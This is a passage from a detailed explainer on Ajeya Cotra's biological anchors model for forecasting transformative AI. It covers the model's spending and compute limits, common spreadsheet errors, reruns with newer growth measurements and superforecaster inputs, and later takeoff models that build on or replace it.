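| After 2078 | GDP | 0.013 | 78 |

Once spending reaches its limit, it grows only with GDP, at 3% a year. After 2078, this growth is the only thing that still raises the budget. The spreadsheet uses gradual curves instead of sharp steps, so the slowdown begins earlier.

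The curve therefore flattens late in the century largely because of the limits Cotra chose. The flattening isn't evidence that AI progress will slow in the 2070s. If compute prices kept falling after 2078, the curve would rise faster than it does in her forecast.

The shapes of the distributions also flatten the curve. By 2100, the budget covers about 95% or more of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome distributions, so extra compute adds almost no probability there. Most of the remaining probability is in the upper parts of the other three distributions.

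The curve can't reach 100% because Cotra treats N as the probability of no transformative AI this century, an assumption she calls somewhat conservative. With N fixed at 10%, the probability can't exceed 90%, however large the budget. If breakthroughs lower N to 3% by 2100, the maximum rises to 97%.

With gradual levelling, the 2100 budget is about 4e35 FLOP. Using the bell curves, the total probability is then about 73% if N stays at 10%, and 79% if N falls to 3%. Much of the gap between these totals and the ceiling arises because the budget covers only about two thirds of the long-horizon distribution and slightly less than half of the evolution distribution.

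### From affordable to arrives

To turn the date of affordability into a date for transformative AI, Cotra considers why it might arrive later or earlier. The Alignment Newsletter lists three groups of reasons for a later date:

- Data, training environments or human feedback may run short. Cotra doesn't expect these to be the bottleneck, but she is far from certain.
- Any specific plan for training the model is likely to run into engineering problems. The system has to be reliable and robust, for instance, and the scaling laws might break down before the model is large enough.
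- Research could stall because of regulation, a global catastrophe or a loss of interest and funding.

It also lists three reasons for an earlier date:

- Researchers may find a cheaper route than training a single large model.
- The requirement describes a model with roughly the same balance of abilities as a person. A model that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others could be cheaper to train and still transform the economy.
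- The trends probably won't stop completely at the limits in the spreadsheet.

Karnofsky adds that AI systems could speed up their own development before they become transformative. They might earn enough money to pay for larger training runs, or help researchers make compute cheaper. The spreadsheet doesn't include this feedback, because its spending and compute price curves are fixed in advance, regardless of what AI can do in a given year.

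The balance between these reasons changes over time. The probabilities for the next few years are probably too high, because researchers have little time to find a cheaper method, and a shortage of data or an engineering problem could easily cause a delay. The probabilities for several decades from now are probably too low, because researchers will have had time to solve those problems and look for other methods. Cotra guesses that the two effects roughly cancel out at the median of 2052, and she rounds her median for the arrival of transformative AI to 2050.

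She reaches this conclusion by judgement, and the spreadsheet contains no calculation for it. The argument implies that the model's probability goes from too high to too low at some point, but not in which year. According to Karnofsky, the report describes the model as probably too aggressive for the next few years, too conservative more than 50 years out, and most useful in between. A crossover near 2050 fits that description, but so would one in 2040 or 2060. A moderate error in this judgement wouldn't change the median much. If the reasons for delay outweighed the others by 5 percentage points in 2050, the median would be only three or four years later.

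Karnofsky thinks the model is more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, mainly because it seems hard to rule out a more efficient method than brute-force training. He still keeps his own dates close to Cotra's because he prefers to err on the side of caution in such estimates.

The time a training run takes could also delay the arrival of transformative AI. Filan raised this with Cotra, using the example of a run of 1e30 FLOP on a computer that performs 1e20 FLOP/s, which would take 1e10 seconds, or about 300 years. A developer could shorten the run by renting more chips for less time at the same total cost, but only if many chips can work on the training at once.

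Cotra thinks training runs can often process enough data in parallel to finish in a reasonable time. If a model needs 100 million data points, it may be able to process 100,000 at a time and finish in 1,000 successive steps. This works well when each data point is short. If each data point lasts one subjective year, a model that runs 1,000 times as fast as a person takes about nine hours per step, so 1,000 steps take a year. At ten times human speed, the same steps would take a century. Cotra is unsure whether the long-horizon and evolution runs could finish in a reasonable time, and says that accounting for this might push back the late end of her forecast. Training time matters less for the early dates, which depend mostly on runs with shorter horizons.

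### Checks that catch errors

The best first check is to enter Cotra's own inputs and confirm that the spreadsheet gives about 8% for 2030, 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. The user can then change one input at a time. The percentages below show how far common mistakes move the 2050 result in the bell-curve calculation from the correct 47%.

- Units: The budget and the requirement must both be total FLOP, not FLOP/s. A common slip is to divide a chip's FLOP/s by its hourly rental price without multiplying by the 3,600 seconds in an hour. The budget is then 3.6 OOM too low, and the result falls to about 22%. Algorithmic gains in OOM must be powers of 10, so a halving is worth 0.301. Using the natural logarithm, 0.693, makes progress look 2.3 times as fast.
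- Base year: Entering the algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2025 in the row that adjusts each starting requirement raises the result to as much as 52%. A user who measures the requirement again with 2025 algorithms should leave that row at zero. Spending has to be in 2020 dollars throughout.
- Weights: The six weights and N must add up to 100%. If N stays at the template's default of zero, the spreadsheet rescales Cotra's weights to 100% and the result rises to about 53%.
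- Algorithmic gains: Counting the gain twice, in both the requirement and the budget, raises the result to about 65%. The same mistake can occur less visibly when someone enters a published figure for "effective compute" as the budget, since that figure already includes better algorithms.
- Blank template: Leaving the maximum improvement at zero, N at zero and the weights equal gives about 37%. This error is easy to miss because the result looks plausible.
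- Direction: With Cotra's inputs, the probability should never fall from one year to the next or exceed 1 − N. A curve that falls over time usually means that the formula is finding the share of the distribution above the budget instead of below it.

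## Updating the model and checking its structure

Several readers have accepted Cotra's invitation to replace her trends with their own. Their median dates range from the early 2030s to about 2090, and the growth researchers have measured since 2020 supports the early end. Changing the inputs can't fix every weakness, because the spreadsheet leaves out some factors that now drive AI progress.

### Replacing the inputs

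A rerun has six steps:

1. Choose the base year for algorithms. The 2020 distributions can stay if the user enters all progress since 2020 in the row that adjusts the starting requirement. At threefold a year, five years of progress is 243-fold, so the entry for 2025 is −2.4.
2. Reset the price of compute. Hadshar gives Cotra's revised figure for 2025 as 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar.
3. Reset the cost of the largest training run.
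4. Replace the rates. A yearly multiple becomes orders of magnitude (OOM) per year through its base-10 logarithm, so threefold is 0.48.
5. Reconsider the limits. At threefold a year, algorithms gain 2 OOM in about four years and 3 OOM in just over six. A user who changes the rate and keeps Cotra's limits will therefore see progress stop almost at once under some hypotheses.
6. Redo the correction for compute that developers have already used. Cotra's version stops at 1e27 FLOP and reflects what anyone had tried by 2020.

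Step 3 uses the amount a developer could pay, which may be far more than anyone has paid. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 1e26 FLOP, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). At Cotra's revised price, 1e26 FLOP costs about $26 million, while her $1 billion budget for 2025 would buy 3.8e27 FLOP.

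### Avoiding double counting

Cheaper compute and better algorithms have the same effect on the result, so it's easy to count one improvement twice. An improvement belongs under compute prices if it makes each FLOP cheaper, and under algorithms if it reduces the number of FLOP that training takes.

| Improvement | Where to enter it |
|---|---|
| Cheaper chips, bulk discounts, less precise numbers | FLOP per dollar |
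| Software that keeps chips busier | FLOP per dollar, through utilisation |
| Better network designs and training data | Algorithmic progress |
| The Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data | The data formula or algorithmic progress |
| Mixture-of-experts designs | FLOP per subjective second or algorithmic progress |

For the last two rows, the user has to count the improvement in only one place. Software for chips can be counted twice, but forecasters can also leave it out altogether. Marius Hobbhahn argues in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress misses the gains from compilers, software libraries and specialised chips. Some of those gains raise utilisation, which Cotra's revised price already includes, so adding all of them to the algorithmic rate would count that part twice.

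Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separate the effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware on the cost of running a model. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Part of that drop came from competition between sellers, so they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they found a drop of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. Entering the full five- to tenfold drop as algorithmic progress would count cheaper hardware twice and treat price competition as a technical advance. Even the threefold figure is for running models, and the cost of training them could fall at a different rate.

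### The superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar's rerun takes its trends from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting competition. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8e18 (2025, revised) | 7e17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
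| Doubling time of spending | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution for the 2020 requirement and also tried the ends of the superforecasters' 90% confidence intervals.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
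| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Slow growth in spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. The algorithmic input matters much less. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time to allow for the narrowness of image classification, as Cotra had done with hers, the results barely changed.

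Some of the disagreement comes from the tournament's questions. Forecasters estimated a chip's retail price at release, whereas Cotra's revised price includes the discounts large companies get. The question about algorithms covered only image classification up to 2030, and Hadshar extended the answers to 2100.

The superforecasters' spending forecast now looks too low. Their inputs imply a budget of 1.3e28 FLOP in 2050, which would cost about $3.4 billion at Cotra's revised price for 2025. A large AI company could pay that today, so the 20% result is a poor guide to the model's current output.

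The superforecasters' inputs imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but that figure doesn't represent what they believed. In a survey after the tournament, their median was 3.75%, so most of them must have rejected the 2020 requirement or the model itself. The survey answers also deserve caution because they are inconsistent. The survey defined transformative AI as economic growth above 15% in a year, and the same group gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, although the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

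### The growth measured since 2020

Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions, and those of a related model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, with Epoch AI's measurements. Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together raised effective compute about 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI measured for physical compute alone.

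OpenAI used about 3e23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. The medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight in Cotra's mixture, has a median of 3e34 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude more.

| Growth in effective compute | OOM per year | Years to gain 11 OOM | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7-fold (measured) | 1.03 | 11 | 2031 |
| 3.6-fold (assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 0.56 | 20 | 2040 |
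| 2.6-fold (Cotra's central inputs after 2025) | 0.42 | 26 | 2046 |

The last row shows that growth of 3.6-fold a year is faster than Cotra's own long-run assumption. Her trends also level off, so her curve doesn't reach the medium-horizon median until the late 2040s.

The bell curves that gave 47% for 2050, close to Cotra's published 46%, can extend this calculation to all six hypotheses. At the measured rates, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 1e29 FLOP, equivalent to 6e33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The result depends heavily on steps 5 and 6 of the rerun.

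| Version | By 2030 | Year it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured growth, no limit on algorithms | about 40% | 2031 |
| The same, after ruling out compute already used by 2026 | about 30% | 2032 |
| Measured growth, with Cotra's limits on total algorithmic improvement | about 25% | about 2040 |

The second version assumes that transformative AI would already exist if it required less than the effective compute of 2026, which is about 4.5e29 FLOP on this trend. This assumption is probably too strong, since businesses may need years to make full use of a trained model.

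In the third version, the limits delay the median by nine years, even though measured progress has already used up the smaller ones. Part of the delay comes from the limit on spending. If compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year while its price halved every 2.5 years, the largest run would cost about $7 billion in 2030 and would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP by about 2034. Compute would then grow much more slowly, so a forecast that hadn't reached 50% by that year would take much longer to get there.

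Astral Codex Ten also reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model. The date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole change to faster growth, but faster growth alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

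Simple arithmetic gives similar dates. Training GPT-4 took roughly 3e25 FLOP in 2022. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from there, it would reach 1e36 FLOP in about 2032 and 2e32 FLOP in about 2029. The 2030 result therefore depends partly on a judgement about automation that is much harder to check than the growth rates.

Hobbhahn's 2022 rerun of Cotra's model also changed the requirement and gave a median of 2036. He shortened the time algorithmic progress takes to halve the compute requirement to between 1.3 and 1.6 years, gave more weight to the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, and set a transformative model's FLOP per subjective second at about a third of the brain's, compared with ten times in Cotra's model. That last change lowers the neural network requirements by 2.7 OOM, while the faster algorithmic progress adds only about 0.6 OOM between 2025 and 2036. By December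 2023 he thought even this forecast was too slow and put his own median at 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew his one argument for later dates, that chips would improve more slowly than Cotra assumed, because he had measured chip performance at a numerical precision that machine learning no longer uses.

The compute that developers have used without producing a transformative model is more direct evidence for updating the requirement than what AI systems can do. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative, and that this rules out the short-horizon hypothesis. But the hypothesis is about the length of a data point in training, not the length of a task.

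### Recent estimates of algorithmic progress

Threefold a year is one estimate among several, and they differ in what they count as progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C. They related the score to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell about sixfold a year.

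The estimate is very sensitive to k, which appears in the exponent. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while using the Llama 3.1 models gives a k of 0.12 and a yearly gain of about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1- to 50-fold.

Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, also led a study of training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues rebuilt older and newer language models and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. An earlier statistical study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period, or 2.8-fold a year.

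| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time to halve the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, as Astral Codex Ten reports it | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 5 months |

With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon median in 2033 if the annual algorithmic gain were twofold, and in 2028 if it were sixfold. The recent estimates of algorithmic progress therefore give dates about five years apart, and all of them are faster than Cotra's.

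Evidence from 2026 points to the faster end. In November OpenAI published the record of its models' loss after pretraining, the first stage of training. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and his compute figures are consistent with this. By those figures, training compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, from 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in 2020 to 1e26 in 2026, so algorithms must have contributed more than the usual, higher estimates of compute would imply.

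Neither result gives a rate that a user can enter in the spreadsheet. Converting a fall in loss into a saving in compute requires a scaling law, and the size of the saving depends on which law is used. This loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

### Whether one rate holds at every scale

In Cotra's spreadsheet, the algorithmic gain doesn't depend on the size of the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues challenge this assumption.

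They compared the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss that takes more compute. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage at about 1e22 FLOP, typical of a large training run in 2023. At that scale, switching to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and this benefit also grows with scale. All the other improvements they counted contribute a combined factor of only 2.6. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain since 2012 might be just 20-fold.

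The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which design is used as the baseline. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and invented nothing new, the models' efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between those designs widens with scale. Their efficiency would stay at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

A forecaster using the biological anchors model needs to measure progress relative to the algorithms of 2020, which already included the Transformer. Leaving out the 352-fold gain reduces the 3,360-fold total to about 10-fold. If all of that progress came between 2017 and 2023, the rate was 1.5-fold a year, close to Cotra's original rate. Including all of the unexplained gap between the 3,360-fold total and the 22,000-fold estimate raises the rate to about twofold a year.

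That is the best defence of Cotra's slow rates, but it covers only part of what developers have improved. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning, and they didn't test better training data themselves. Their largest network had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues measure overall capability, which reflects all these improvements, but they assume the yearly gain is the same at every scale because they lack the data to test this assumption.

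If gains do depend on scale, algorithmic progress will slow when growth in spending slows. Suppose, hypothetically, that each tenfold increase in compute brings an extra 0.2 OOM of efficiency. While compute grows 3.6-fold a year, efficiency rises 1.3-fold a year without any new idea, but that gain stops once the budget stops growing. Cotra's spreadsheet would not show the slowdown, because its algorithmic curves continue regardless of the budget. It could also understate efficiency gains, because the runs that matter most to her forecast would use at least a billion times more compute than the 2023 budgets.

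### Trends as single numbers

Hobbhahn's objection that the model is overconfident, because each trend is a single number, can be put to a rough test. Suppose the growth of effective compute had a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM a year, slightly less than the error that later measurements revealed. The uncertainty accumulates, reaching 2.5 OOM after five years and 7.5 after fifteen. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, whose own standard deviation is about 4 OOM, the share within the budget changes as follows:

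| Year | Fixed trends | Uncertain trends |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 11% |
| 2040 | 32% | 41% |
| 2050 | 54% | 51% |

Uncertainty about the trends moves every probability towards 50%, which spreads the dates in both directions. Hobbhahn is right that Cotra's curve is too narrow, but the table also shows that wider inputs would have corrected only a small part of the error for 2030. The measured growth rates raise the total for that year from 8% to about 40%, mostly by moving the centre of the forecast earlier.

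### How much depends on the price of compute

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model is mostly a restatement of one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford enough to rerun even evolution. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that cheaper compute is only one of many background assumptions, and that working out a date from them is still useful. He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law fails.

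Holding each trend in turn at its 2025 value while the others continue shows how much it contributes. These figures use Cotra's original inputs and the same bell curves as before.

| Trend held at its 2025 value | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Algorithms | 31% |
| Spending | 27% |
| Price of compute | 25% |

nostalgebraist's description is too strong for the years up to 2050, when price matters only slightly more than spending, but it fits the rest of the century much better. If the price stopped falling after 2025, the probability for 2100 would drop from about 73% to 33%, because spending and algorithms reach their limits early.

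Nostalgebraist also argued more broadly that an elaborate model's result can depend mostly on one or two loosely estimated numbers, and gave algorithmic progress as another example. Alexander conceded this.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra fixed her curves in advance, so they leave out any speed-up that AI brings to research. If effective compute is 4 orders of magnitude short of a requirement, closing the gap takes 3.9 years at the measured rates. It would take 2.6 years if AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress.

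AI has begun to speed up AI research, though the size of the effect is in dispute. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that research at the company had sped up over the past year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

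*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose staff become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. In one of the paper's formulas, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up 2.1-fold. If research compute quadruples too, progress speeds up fourfold, partly because of the extra computers.

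One way to add the missing feedback is to multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by an estimate of how much AI helps each researcher. Tadepalli's argument implies that this would overstate the effect unless research compute also grew. The spreadsheet has an input for the cost of the final training run but none for research compute.

### Training time and compute at run time

Epoch AI's measured growth in compute comes partly from longer training runs, a factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored. A company that uses the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice the FLOP. Whether run length needs its own input depends on how the user measures spending. Cotra uses the cost of renting compute for the run, which rises with the run's length, so her spending trend already covers it. Someone who enters a trend in the cost of chips and data centres has to add run length separately.

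Compute at run time is a more serious omission. Since 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, which is 1 OOM, or one year of progress at the measured rate. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' capability scores began rising nearly twice as fast from about April 2024, and they link the faster progress to reasoning models. However, in simulations without any acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

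Alexander considers this shift too small to matter much for a model that covers so many orders of magnitude. That seems right for the training requirement, but long reasoning also makes a model more expensive to use. At Cotra's central value of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, an hour of work takes 3.6e19 FLOP and costs about $9.50 at her revised 2025 price. If each hour of useful work required ten hours of reasoning, it would cost about $95, which is more than the hourly cost of many workers the model might replace. Cotra's model estimates when someone could afford to train the system without checking whether enough customers could afford to run it.

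### New methods and tasks that training can't reach

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He distrusted the biological quantities and expected someone to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Alexander, no such approach had appeared by early 2026, and progress had stayed smooth and measurable. But Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that timelines would be short, either because deep learning worked sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers found something better while they waited.

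Reasoning models could count as the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind, although they still depend on large training runs. His doubts about the biological quantities are harder to answer with data. Averaging six hypotheses reduces error only if at least some of them are relevant to how developers will build the system. A roughly accurate forecast doesn't prove that they are.

The model could also be too optimistic. Karnofsky points out on his blog, Cold Takes, that some tasks may be impossible to learn even with huge amounts of trial and error. Cotra covers this case with the 10% probability she assigns to "none is enough", but that figure is a single judgement that more data on prices or spending can't improve.

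### What later models keep and replace

Davidson's 2023 model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, keeps Cotra's way of estimating the training requirement but adds a feedback that hers lacks. AI systems begin to automate software and hardware research before they reach AGI, which speeds up further progress. One input to the model is the gap in effective compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap is 4 OOM, and the median time to cross it is three years, according to the abstract on the site of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). At the 0.42 OOM a year in Cotra's central inputs, crossing it would take more than nine years.

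GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, works in much the same way. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, departs further from biological anchors by dropping the comparison with the brain. Instead, it extends the trend in METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and estimates what length would correspond to automating all of a company's coding.

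| Component of Cotra's model | Davidson (2023) | GATE (2025) | AI Futures (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement from biology | Keeps it | Keeps it | Replaces it with a trend in task length |
| Effective compute as compute times software efficiency | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Fixed path for algorithms | Replaces it with research that AI helps to do | Replaces it in the same way | Replaces it with separate estimates of AI's coding ability and research judgement |
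| Hardware progress unaffected by AI | Replaces it | Replaces it | Keeps it |
| Central date | AGI in about 2040 | AGI in 2034 | Full automation of coding in about 2032 |

The dates in the last row aren't directly comparable, since automating a company's coding is a less demanding milestone than AGI. The AI Futures model also runs many simulations with different parameter values, which addresses Hobbhahn's complaint about single numbers.

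Dropping the biological requirement removes the widest distribution in Cotra's model but replaces it with a new guess about how long a coding task an AI system must be able to complete before it can replace a whole team. Nobody knows that length, or whether the trend in task length will continue that far. How the model treats AI's effect on research matters just as much. When the AI Futures team revised their estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, their forecast date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, a larger shift than new data on AI systems had caused.
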